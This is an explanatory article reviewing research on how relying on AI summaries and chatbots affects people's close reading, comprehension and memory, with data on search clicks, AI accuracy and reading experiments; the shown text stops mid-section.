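# How delegating close reading to AI affects people's own skill at interpreting texts

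## What close reading is and how people learn it

Close reading means working out what a text says, implies and leaves open by attending to its exact wording and structure. The term comes from literary studies. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the ability to understand, explain, interpret, evaluate and critique works of culture, and notes that nearly every high school English class in North America teaches it. Lawyers read statutes, contracts and judicial opinions with the same kind of attention, and historians read letters and diaries that way. The source is the original text of any kind, as opposed to a summary or interpretation of it.

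Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarise a long court judgment in seconds and answer questions about it. A reader who lets an AI do some or all of the reading is delegating it. Delegation is a form of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task. Using a shopping list or satellite navigation is also offloading. Much offloading is harmless, and some frees attention for harder things, but delegating reading is a concern because the work itself may benefit the reader. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues warn in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* that people who depend on a model for explanations may explain less to themselves, and that this self-explanation is essential to comprehension.

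### What a reader builds from a text

The psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed an influential account of comprehension, the construction-integration model, in *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (1988). In the construction step, words call up meanings and associations with little regard for context, so "bank" may bring up both rivers and money. In the integration step, the meanings that fit together strengthen one another and the rest drop away.

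Kintsch and Rawson's *Comprehension* describes three levels in a reader's mental representation of a text. The lowest is the wording. The next is the textbase, the network of statements expressed in the text, grouped by topic. The highest is the situation model, the reader's mental picture of what the text describes, built from those statements, inference and prior knowledge. When people read that a turtle is on a log and that a fish is swimming under the log, most know at once that the turtle is above the fish, though neither sentence contains that fact.

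Kintsch and Rawson show that a reader can understand a text at one level but not another, using two sentences from a lesson on the heart. The sentences are about the valves that blood passes through from the upper chambers to the lower ones. A reader with a correct textbase could recite the sentences and report that they concern valves, but could not make correct inferences about how the heart works without a picture of how the chambers are arranged.

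Readers forget a text's exact wording first. Graesser and Zwaan observe that readers usually retain the exact words of only the clause they are processing. This hardly matters for a novel, but even a careful reader of a contract has to return to the page whenever a question depends on whether the text says "may" or "must".

The philosopher Carolyn Culbertson draws a related distinction between having true beliefs about a text and understanding it. In *Why Natural Language Processing is Not Reading* (2025), she argues that close reading aims at understanding, which takes time and grows out of the connections readers make to their own lives and beliefs. She describes language models as systems that infer and apply the rules of a language, which fits current models poorly, but her distinction does not depend on that description. A person can learn many true statements about a book from a summary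 and still be unable to do much with them.

### What experts do that novices do not

Kintsch and Rawson liken skilled adults' ordinary reading to perception, which requires deliberate reasoning only when understanding breaks down. That description does not fit expert readers of difficult sources well. The educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked eight historians and eight high school students to think aloud while reading eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolutionary War. Wineburg (1991) reports in *On the Reading of Historical Texts* that the historians often slowed down even when they understood the text, because they were asking what the author was trying to achieve.

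The students had studied history for four years, and their test scores were well above the average for college applicants. Still, they checked who had written a document before reading it only 31% of the time, compared with 98% for the historians. One document, a school textbook passage in which embattled farmers "stood their ground" against British troops, contradicts eyewitness accounts from both sides. The historians ranked it the least trustworthy of the eight, below an extract from a novel, but a student with perfect grades ranked it the most trustworthy. None of the students asked why the author had put "rebels" in quotation marks, or noticed that the same men were called "patriots" a few lines later.

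Factual knowledge does not explain the gap. Two of the students identified more names and terms from the Revolution than one of the historians did. A medievalist who identified only a third of them still read the colonists' official letter much as the specialists did, as an attempt to blame the king's government while professing loyalty to the king. Wineburg argues that the students saw texts as carriers of information, so they had no reason to look for a purpose behind them.

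Sixteen people are a small sample, and the historians differed from the students in age and years of training as well as in reading habits. The experts were not always right, either. Two historians took a diarist's use of "peasants" in 1775 as a sign of class contempt, but Wineburg points out that the word could simply have meant people who worked the land. Wineburg's *Reading Abraham Lincoln* (1998) gives better evidence that the skill is partly separate from knowledge of the subject. In that study, a specialist and a non-specialist historian read documents on Lincoln and slavery. The non-specialist soon got lost in the details, but he eventually reached roughly the interpretation from which the specialist had started. Teachers do not automatically acquire the habit through their careers, either. Waring and Cowgill's *Historical Thinking* partly repeated the 1991 study with teachers in place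 of historians, and the teachers, like the students, struggled with the sources.

Researchers have found similar differences in law. In 1987 Mary Lundeberg asked ten legal experts and ten novices, who were good readers without legal training, to think aloud while reading a judicial opinion. According to Oates's summary in *Beating the Odds* (1997), almost all the experts began by noting the parties, the court, the judge and the date, and most said whether they agreed with the court's reasoning. Very few novices did either. The experts were also more likely to preview the opinion, reread selected parts, and invent hypothetical cases to test the rule. About the same number of experts and novices underlined text.

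Lundeberg's novices were not law students, so part of the difference must come from legal knowledge. Christensen (2007), in *Legal Reading and Success in Law School*, removed much of the difference in legal knowledge by comparing first-year students from the top and bottom halves of a class who had taken the same first-semester courses. The more successful students read a judicial opinion differently, and their strategies correlated with their grades. In an earlier study that Oates also reports, Dorothy Deegan watched twenty first-year students read a law review article. Those in the top quarter of the class spent 59% of their time posing and solving problems about the text, compared with 40% for those in the bottom quarter, who spent more time paraphrasing and noting details.

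Both comparisons are correlational, so neither shows that teaching a strategy raises grades. Able students may read well and score well for the same underlying reason. Deegan's division of reading time is still useful for thinking about AI, because a summary supplies something close to the paraphrase but leaves readers to pose problems themselves, which they may or may not do.

The habits that mark an expert also differ from field to field. The literary theorist Stanley Fish used the term "interpretive community" for a group, such as a profession or discipline, that shares texts and standards for reading them. Its members tend to find the same things in a text because they have learned to look for them. The legal scholar Martin Davies, whom Oates quotes, took a similar view of the common law: "no text has meaning without a readership." Some readings are still plainly wrong because they ignore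 words on the page. But a community may accept several readings as reasonable, and Zhi and colleagues regard this as the distinguishing feature of close reading. In such cases, researchers cannot score people against a single answer key and need graders who know the community's standards.

### Why effort builds memory and skill

Memory research partly explains how such habits form. In some of the experiments reported in *Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory*, Craik and Tulving (1975) asked college students a question about a word's typeface, sound or meaning, then showed them the word for a fifth of a second. The students did not know that a memory test would follow. In the first experiment, among words for which the correct answer was yes, they later recognised 18% after a question about capital letters, 78% after one about rhyme and 96% after one about whether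 the word fitted a sentence. Time spent did not explain the difference, since in another experiment a slow task about only a word's form left weaker memories than a quick question about its meaning.

The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork extend the point from memory to learning in general. They use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder and slower but make its results last longer. Their examples in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011) include spacing out study sessions, mixing topics and taking tests instead of rereading. They also describe the generation effect, in which people learn more over the long term from producing an answer than from being given one. If an AI offers an interpretation before the reader has attempted one, the reader loses the opportunity to learn this way.

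The Bjorks separate performance, which a teacher can observe during practice, from learning, which shows only later or in another setting. The two can move in opposite directions. In one experiment they describe, people learned to calculate the volumes of solids by practising either one formula at a time or several mixed together. A week later, the mixed group solved 63% of new problems and the other group solved 20%. In another experiment, people studied paintings by twelve artists and then had to attribute new paintings. They did better when the artists were mixed, yet most believed they had learned more from seeing each artist's work in a block. Learning to recognise a style from examples is fairly close to what a reader of poems or judgments learns to do.

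The Bjorks say a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the background to overcome it. Otherwise, it is merely an obstacle. Christensen quotes the novelist and lawyer Scott Turow, who compared reading cases in his first year at Harvard Law School to "stirring concrete with my eyelashes". An AI that explained the vocabulary might help such a student get to the part of the work that teaches something, so the theory does not predict that all assistance does harm. The experiments behind the theory also mostly used word lists, formulas, pictures and movements. It is reasonable to infer that their results extend to interpreting a forty-page judgment, but this needs to be tested directly.

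### A clause and its summary

Suppose a lease says, "After the first twelve months the Tenant may end this lease by giving two months' written notice, except that the Tenant may not give notice while any rent remains unpaid." A plausible summary would be, "After the first year, the tenant can leave on two months' written notice." The summary is accurate for most tenants most of the time.

Now a tenant in the fifteenth month sends the notice while still owing part of last month's rent. Under the clause, the lease does not end two months later, because the tenant was not entitled to give notice that day. Anyone who has read only the summary will think it does. Paying the arrears the next day may not make the notice valid, since the exception concerns the moment of giving notice, so it is safer to pay and then send a new one. It is also unclear from the clause whether rent that the tenant disputes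 counts as "unpaid".

In Kintsch's terms, a reader can have a perfect textbase of the summary but still have a wrong situation model of the lease. Rereading the summary more carefully will not help, because nothing in it shows that the exception was left out.

Summarising is only one of the jobs that a reader can hand over:

| Job delegated | What the AI does with the lease | What remains for the reader |
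|---|---|---|
| Finding | Locates the clauses about ending the lease | Reading them, and trusting that no relevant clause is missing |
| Summarising | Restates the clause in a sentence | Working out how it applies to this tenant |
| Interpreting | Argues that disputed rent does or does not count as "unpaid" | Testing that argument against the wording |
| Judging | Recommends sending the notice now or waiting | Accepting or rejecting the advice |

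A tenant who uploads a lease to an AI and asks "Can I leave in March?" delegates all of the close reading. A lawyer who asks only for the relevant clause numbers still does nearly all of it. Research on "using AI to read" may cover either kind of use, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

### Four claims that need different evidence

People who worry that AI weakens reading may mean any of four things. The mildest is that a reader understands a particular text less well when using AI. Researchers can test this in a single session by randomly assigning people to read with or without an AI, then taking the AI away and asking about the text, preferably with a second test some days later. The questions have to test the reader's situation model and grasp of the text's exceptions, because a test of the main points would favour people who read a summary.

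Comprehension test answers are weak evidence of whether readers check less when they use AI, because someone may understand an AI's account perfectly without ever opening the source. To measure checking, researchers need to record what people open and for how long, or plant errors in the AI's output and see who catches them. Psychologists who study automation call one form of reduced checking automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it usually works.

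Deskilling, the loss of a skill that a person once had, takes longer to demonstrate. Researchers need to measure how well experienced readers do before they begin to delegate, let them delegate for a period, and then give them an unaided test, meaning one taken without the AI, on new texts. They also need a comparison group that keeps reading for itself, since skill can change for other reasons. A poor score on one text after one session with an AI is not evidence of deskilling, because the same person might read the next text as well as ever.

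Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because an AI did the work that would have taught it. It can't be measured as a decline, since beginners don't yet have the skill. The only way to detect it is to follow beginners through their training, some with AI and some without, and give both groups the same test without AI at the end. Marks for coursework done with AI can't replace that test because, as the Bjorks argue, performance during practice is a poor guide to learning. In professions that train by apprenticeship, where juniors learn by reading for their seniors, such a study would have to run for years.

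## How much reading people hand to AI and how accurate its readings are

AI can affect reading on a large scale only if many people let it read for them instead of opening the source. Browsing records are better evidence of this than surveys because they show what people opened and do not depend on memory. Most of these records concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began placing at the top of many search pages in 2024.

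### What people open after seeing a summary

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, recorded the browsing of 900 adults who had agreed to install tracking software. Participants clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one (*Google users are less likely to click on links*, 2025). They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

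Google tends to produce summaries for longer searches and for questions, so people may have clicked less because of what they were asking. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same records, controlling for the length and form of each search and for differences between people. People still clicked less when there was a summary, but the team does not call this effect causal because the summaries were not randomly assigned. The team had also rerun the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some people may originally have seen a different page.

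Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with both problems in an experiment the following winter. They recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid each AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people either noticed no change or were unsure. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people who had it hidden. The summaries raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

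Both groups rated their search experience about the same, so people did not seem to miss the summaries. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked stayed on the page for about as long whether or not they had seen a summary. That does not fit Google's claim that its summaries send websites better visits, which would suggest that the lost clicks were mostly idle ones. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in other languages and estimated that AI Overviews cut traffic to the English ones by about 15%. This result covers only one large website, but it is consistent with the experiment.

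In late 2024, The Washington Post showed AI answers to a randomly chosen group of readers when they searched its archive. The answers appeared above the normal results and linked to the articles they drew on. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the behaviour of 37,561 readers. Those who received AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened 6% more articles overall. The share of searches that led to a click on a cited article rose by 14 percentage points. These readers were already on a newspaper's website, presumably because they wanted to read the news, and the links led to other pages of the same site. The paper also reports an 82% rise in "information consumption", but that figure counts every AI answer on the screen as consumed, whether or not anyone read it.

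The other study, *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), tracked whole browsing sessions by 226 US Chrome users. In sessions where people used a search engine but no chatbot, they visited an average of 17.2 websites if an AI summary appeared at some point and 12.1 if none did. This doesn't show that summaries lead people to visit more sites, because complicated questions both trigger more summaries and send people to more sites, and longer sessions offer more chances for a summary to appear. Among chatbot users, the difference shrank to about 1.7 sites once the researchers adjusted for session length, the type of search and differences between people. The study also counted every website, so the total would include shopping sites that someone visited after reading a summary of a medical study.

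The two sets of findings are compatible. A summary makes people less likely to open its sources, at least on Google, but they may still browse as much as before. Many of the lost clicks would probably not have led to close reading, since someone who wants a film's release date does not intend to study a page.

### What students and professionals delegate

There are fewer records of how people use AI when they have a particular text to read. The most detailed come from *Self-Regulated Reading with AI Support* (Fu, Wester and colleagues, 2026), which followed 15 undergraduates through eight weeks of an introductory AI course at an American university in early 2025. Most of the assigned readings were 5 to 20 pages long. For each one, students could submit either a written reflection of 200 to 500 words or the log of a conversation with an AI about the text, and everyone in the class chose the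 log.

The assignment required at least three prompts, and students wrote exactly three in 72% of the 239 sessions. They nearly always began by asking for a summary or an explanation. By the third prompt, about half of the requests were about implications, applications or comparisons, so students were moving towards harder questions when most of them stopped. Only 5% of all prompts were requests to evaluate the reading's evidence, methods or credibility, which is close to the question that Wineburg's historians asked of every document. In one session, a student asked for a summary, then a more digestible version, then an expansion. The student remarked afterwards that the first answer had missed several key details, so the student had presumably looked at the article too.

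Fu and colleagues drew on students' written comments and interviews with five students after the course. They concluded that some students were reading "through" AI rather than with it, using the summary to decide which parts of the original deserved attention. "The AI output became the text," Fu told Tech & Learning (*The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research*).

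The study can't show how common this is, because the sample was tiny, the logs do not record how much of each original the students read, and the rule about three prompts shaped the main result. The figures probably overstate how engaged the class was, since the researchers left out three students who had used only short generic prompts or pasted the same ones every week. The mix of prompts stayed much the same for eight weeks, even though the course taught prompting techniques and assigned readings on overdependence. *Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI*, an earlier analysis of 124 sessions by Fu and Hiniker, found a drift towards passive reading over the weeks, which the larger study did not confirm.

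Summarising may make up a smaller share of AI use when students aren't required to discuss a text with an AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment with 211 undergraduates, some of whom could use any AI tool they liked. Of the students allowed to use AI, 56% asked ChatGPT to explain concepts and 16% asked it to summarise readings. In the browsing data that Gholami and colleagues collected, about two-thirds of chatbot conversations were requests for information, and 24% of those, or roughly one conversation in six overall, were requests to summarise or condense something.

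The available figures for professionals come mostly from surveys. In the American Bar Association's annual technology survey, 30% of lawyers reported using AI in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Thomson Reuters reported in 2025 that 26% of legal organisations were using generative AI, up from 14%, but it sells AI research tools to lawyers, so it has an interest in the result. Both figures are probably too low by now. They are also weak evidence about reading, because they do not separate finding clauses from interpreting them.

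### How accurate the AI's account is

People who don't open a source depend on the AI for what they know about it. Recent systems do well on simple facts from short texts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. On questions from one additional day, the best systems' accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to answer without a list of options. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

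More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong article or failing to find a relevant one. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always extracted the right answer. Of the four jobs a reader can delegate, finding was the weak one here, though the questions tested facts such as dates, places and figures and did not require interpretation.

The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed details of real events to create subtly false premises, and accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model. The most susceptible model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Readers who half remember an article and ask an AI about it may therefore have an error confirmed that opening the article would have corrected.

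Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran a similar check on a larger scale in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They collected 7,583 of Google's AI summaries in March and April 2026, used an AI model to split them into 98,020 separate claims, and had it compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. In most of these cases no cited page mentioned the claim, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted a page cited for them. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described a single loop around it.

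The true rate may be lower, because the researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Some weather claims also failed only because the forecast had changed before the researchers saved the page. More than half of the searches were about sports, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy on legal or scholarly questions. Health summaries did better than most, with support for 95% of claims.

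The same data help explain why reports on AI accuracy differ so widely. About 89% of claims had support, but a typical summary makes about a dozen claims, so only 42% of summaries had support for every one. Someone who reads a whole summary is more likely than not to find at least one unsupported claim, though that claim may be trivial or true.

Studies that grade whole answers give more alarming numbers for this reason. In 2025, journalists from 22 public-service media organisations graded more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. According to the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, almost half had at least one significant issue and a fifth had major accuracy problems. The journalists also marked answers down for poor sourcing, missing context and mixing opinion with fact. According to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly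 half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, 72% of answers from Google's Gemini had significant sourcing problems, compared with below 25% for every other assistant. These results are too old to show how any particular product performs now, and the more recent tests show that factual accuracy has improved considerably.

None of these figures measures how often a summary leaves out something important. Xu and colleagues only checked whether the claims in a summary appeared in the source, so the one-sentence summary of the lease would probably have passed their test even though it omits the exception for unpaid rent.

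Errors also differ in what it takes to discover them:

| Error | Example | How a reader could discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated information | ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope months after his death | Following the news |
| Conflict with the cited source | Artemis II "orbits" the Moon | Opening the cited page, or knowing the subject |
| Claim absent from every cited source | A ticket seller for the Coachella festival that no cited page mentions | Opening all the cited pages |
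| Disagreement between cited sources | A film's release year, which two pages give differently | Opening more than one cited page |
| Missing exception | The lease summary without the condition about unpaid rent | Reading the clause itself |

A well-informed reader may catch the first two without help. The others leave no sign in the answer, and the missing exception is the hardest to find because the reader has no particular claim to check.

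### Longer and harder texts

There is less evidence on books, judgments and poems, and it is older. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for detailed plot summaries of 25 classics. The models wrote some summaries from memory and others from the full text, then judged which were more complete. They usually chose the summaries written from the full text, but chose those written from memory in most of the comparisons for *Ulysses* and some of those for *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete even though it had the whole poem.

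The judges looked for completeness, so they might have credited a summary for an invented episode, although the researchers read samples for those four books and generally agreed with the verdicts. A model can summarise a famous novel well from what it learned in training, so a good summary of one is poor evidence that the model will do as well with a contract nobody has written about.

Summarizing a plot is also very different from close reading. KRISTEVA, a benchmark published by Peiqi Sui and colleagues in 2025, comes nearest to testing close reading. It contains 1,331 multiple-choice questions adapted from university classroom exercises, on topics such as how a passage's style contributes to its meaning. Leading models of the time scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, and experienced human readers beat them on ten of the eleven tasks. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores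 are not a reliable guide to today's AI. Multiple-choice questions also require a single correct answer, which close reading often doesn't have, and better models can't remove that limit.

In law, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. Between 17% and 33% of the time, the tools misstated the law or cited a source that did not support their answer. These scores are old too, but the second kind of error still matters. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read the judgment to notice that a real case has been cited for something the court never held.

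### Reading was declining before chatbots

Reading scores and habits were already declining when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which makes it hard to identify the effects of delegation in national reading scores. In the 2022 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds and the last round before chatbots became popular, the average reading score across OECD countries was about 10 points lower than in 2018. In the United States, the average reading score of eighth-graders on the National Assessment of Educational Progress fell between 2017 and 2019, then dropped another 3 points by 2022 and 2 more by 2024. Reading for pleasure has declined for longer. In the American Time Use Survey, the share of people who read for pleasure on a given day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023.

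Chatbots could have contributed only to the last part of these declines, and they arrived alongside other changes. The students tested in 2024 had lived through pandemic school closures and had grown up with smartphones. If scores fall further, the older causes may still be at work, and even if scores hold steady, AI may be doing harm that something else, such as better teaching, offsets. The size of the drop doesn't show how much AI contributed, because nobody knows what the scores would have been without it.

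These tests also measure general comprehension, mostly with fairly short passages, so a lawyer could get worse at interpreting statutes without scoring lower. Average scores also combine people who delegate their reading with people who don't. Even if researchers found that heavy users of AI read worse than other people, they would still have to work out whether the AI use or the weaker reading came first, since people who find reading hard have more reason to delegate it.

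## What readers understand and remember when AI reads with or for them

Unlike national reading scores, experiments can isolate the effect of AI. Researchers give some people a text with an AI and others the same text without one, then ask everyone about it. The results depend on what the comparison group did, since AI may look harmful compared with careful note-taking but harmless compared with ordinary reading. They also depend on whether people could still see the AI's words when they answered. Few experiments so far have both compared AI with ordinary reading and removed the AI before the test.

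### Reading a summary instead of the sources

*Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin, Etkin and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment from March 2024 in which 195 Americans aged 18 to 22 were given five passages from practice versions of the ACT, a US college admissions test. Each person read one passage without AI and used a different tool built on GPT-4 for each of the other four. One tool replaced the passage with a summary. Another kept the whole passage but divided it under headings that readers could open and close. A tutor chatbot answered readers' questions about the passage, and a "Socratic" chatbot asked readers questions and discussed their answers. After each passage, people answered ten multiple-choice questions without being able to look back, except at short excerpts that some questions referred to.

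The table gives the share of correct answers, first for everyone and then by people's earlier results on the ACT or its rival, the SAT:

| What people read | Everyone (approx.) | Lower SAT/ACT score | Took neither test | Higher SAT/ACT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 69% | 66.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Summary only | 62% | 61.5% | 56.8% | 67.6% |
| Passage in outline form | 68% | 67.3% | 61.9% | 73.0% |
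| Passage with tutor chatbot | 68% | 66.9% | 61.7% | 74.4% |
| Passage with Socratic chatbot | 71% | 71.7% | 70.2% | 72.1% |

People did worst when they read only the summary. This is expected from the lease example, since a summary leaves out details that some questions depend on. The drop was largest, about 9 points, among people with higher SAT or ACT scores, and was statistically significant only for them. People took the quiz right after reading, so it doesn't show whether they also forget a summary faster than a full text.

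Etkin and colleagues put more weight on their finding that AI tools help weak readers and harm strong ones. They divided participants by their score on the passage they had read without AI. The 71 weaker readers averaged 44.9% on that passage and between 55.4% and 63% with AI, depending on the tool. The 124 stronger readers averaged 82.5% without AI and between 66.5% and 76.3% with it.

Much of this pattern could be regression to the mean. A score on ten questions depends partly on luck, such as a hard passage or a few good guesses. People who score low on one quiz will usually do better on the next, and people who score high will usually do worse, even if their reading hasn't changed. Etkin and colleagues used the same quiz to sort people and to measure how well they read without AI, so luck alone would make the tools seem to help low scorers and hurt high scorers.

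Dividing people by SAT or ACT score avoids this problem, because they had taken those tests up to five years earlier. The contrast is then much weaker. The Socratic chatbot helped the two weaker groups, by 5.5 and 8.1 points, and the summary hurt the strongest group. No other difference was significant.

In the largest set of experiments on AI summaries, people were learning about a topic rather than reading a particular text. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People used either ChatGPT or a Google search to research a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used ChatGPT reported learning less deeply and feeling less invested in their advice, which was also sparser and less original.

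People gained shallower knowledge from a finished synthesis than from separate web links, even when both contained the same facts. Melumad and Yun made this comparison in some versions of their experiment to test whether the Google users had simply found more information. They attribute the difference to the work of finding sources and fitting them together, which the synthesis does for the reader.

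In another version, with about 800 participants, ChatGPT supplied links to its sources. The result was the same, but Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that only about one person in four clicked on any link. The experiment therefore tested the effect of offering sources rather than reading them. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who commented on the study for the magazine, thought following the links would have given people some of the benefits of a web search.

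These experiments are weaker evidence about comprehension than their size suggests. Melumad and Yun relied partly on people's own ratings of how much they had learned, and short advice may reflect less effort as well as less knowledge. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to work harder to make up for a thin summary. But infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes a test in which 1,501 other people also judged the advice, without knowing how the writers had researched it. They found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

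### A chatbot beside the text

Many readers keep the text open and ask a chatbot about it. Kreijkes and colleagues tested this in seven English secondary schools in 2024. Their 405 pupils, aged 14 and 15, spent 10 to 15 minutes studying each of two history passages of just under 400 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis. Every pupil studied one passage with a chatbot and no notes. For the other passage, some only took notes, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. Nobody told them a test would follow.

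Pupils took the test three days later, without the chatbot. For each passage, they had to give facts stated in the text, make inferences that connected different parts of it, and recall everything they could. The team analysed the results of 344 pupils and reported differences as effect sizes, which here express the average gap between a pupil's two scores relative to how much that gap varied between pupils. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

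Compared with using the chatbot alone, taking notes alone raised scores by 0.44 for stated facts, 0.38 for inferences and 0.21 for free recall. On the inference questions, pupils averaged 4.9 points out of 12 after taking notes and 4.0 after using the chatbot. Combining notes with the chatbot had smaller effects of 0.13 for stated facts and 0.14 for inferences, and its effect on free recall (−0.02) was indistinguishable from zero.

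Copying may explain why combining the chatbot with note-taking had a smaller benefit. In about a quarter of the combined sessions, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in a pupil's notes also appeared in the chatbot's answers. Those pupils had done little of the selecting and rephrasing that makes note-taking useful. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that pupils could question the chatbot first and then write notes without it, or that software could block pasting, but they did not test either idea.

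Pupils wrongly rated the chatbot as more helpful than note-taking, and 42% preferred it, while 27% preferred notes. People in the Bjorks' painting experiment made a similar mistake when they favoured the easier way of studying. The chatbot sessions were 1 to 1.5 minutes shorter on average, but time spent did not predict pupils' scores, so the shorter sessions don't seem to explain the result.

This experiment does not show whether pupils understand less with a chatbot than when they simply read, because no group only read the passages. The team left out such a group partly because it could not recruit enough pupils, and partly because it assumed that any active way of studying would be better than passive reading. If that assumption is right, the chatbot may have helped, and notes may have helped more. Pupils were also more used to taking notes. About half often or always did so when reading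 for school, compared with about 15% who used an AI that often.

Etkin and colleagues' experiment with a tutor chatbot is the closest to the missing comparison. Participants who had the chatbot alongside the full passage scored about 68%, and those who had only the passage scored about 69%. These participants were older than the English pupils, used a better model and took the test immediately, so the two experiments aren't exactly comparable. Still, the results give little reason to think that having a chatbot available does much harm to readers who also read the text.

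The English test also measured only what pupils knew about the two passages. Many had asked the chatbot about topics beyond the passages, such as Nelson Mandela's life or why Americans feared communism, and may have learned things the test didn't measure. Pupils expressed doubt about whether the chatbot was trustworthy in only six of 4,929 prompts.

### Interpreting poems with an AI's answer in view

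Poems allow several good readings, while history passages have facts that researchers can test. Zhi and colleagues asked 400 American adults to interpret poems by Linda Pastan, Marilyn Nelson and Langston Hughes. Participants first read each poem alone. They then picked out a striking word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's perspective and a feature of the style, and explained in two or three sentences what each contributed. Some did this with no help, some with one interpretation by GPT-4o below the poem, and some with three available.

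Two graders with English degrees marked the explanations from 1 to 5 without expecting any particular reading. Readers without AI averaged 1.65. One AI interpretation raised scores by 0.865 points, and three raised them by 0.593. The AI made much less difference to whether readers picked out a suitable feature, perhaps because readers without it already did so 80% of the time.

The gain is large, but it is in what people wrote with the AI's help. The AI's interpretations answered the same questions that readers had to answer, and they stayed on the screen while people wrote. In about 15% of the readings, people's answers were identical to the AI's. Those answers averaged about 3.5, close to the 4.0 that graders gave the AI.

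Two answers about Pastan's poem, which compares love to a rushing creek, show why the scores cannot be taken as a measure of skill. The AI chose the phrase "dangerous banks" and explained that it suggests the risks at the edges of a relationship. One reader kept the phrase, reworded the explanation and scored 4 for interpretation. Another borrowed only the AI's layout, chose "every scruple" instead, and explained that love, like the water, sweeps away doubts and careful thinking, but scored 2. The second reader probably did more close reading, though the first wrote the better answer.

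Copying doesn't explain the whole gain. Readers said they had not used the AI in 54.8% of the readings with one interpretation and 47.0% of those with three. (The paper reverses these figures at one point in its text, but its tables support the order given here.) When readers given one interpretation said they had not used it, their readings still averaged 2.19, about half a point more than the readings without AI. They may have learned from the example what a good explanation looks like, or they may have taken more from it than they realised. A further poem without AI could have helped separate these possibilities, but readers who had AI had it for all three poems.

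Zhi and colleagues also found that reading one AI interpretation of a poem raised enjoyment and confidence among readers who had never taken a college humanities course, but not among those who had. Reading three interpretations raised neither, and made the readers who had taken one of these courses less confident. One participant who saw three said that the AI had left nothing more to say.

Readers who relied more on the AI enjoyed the poems less. Among readers shown one AI interpretation, those whose answers overlapped least with it rated their enjoyment at 6.12 out of 7, while those who copied it word for word rated theirs at 4.96. Readers without AI averaged 5.49. Copying may not have caused the lower enjoyment, because readers chose how much to copy, and those who disliked a poem may have copied the interpretation to finish sooner.

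### Asking the AI first or last

At work, people can often choose whether to consult an AI before or after forming a view. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether the order matters. They asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company had contaminated the water supply and was offering money for the clean-up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a newspaper article, a campaign group's pamphlet and a leaked cost estimate, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

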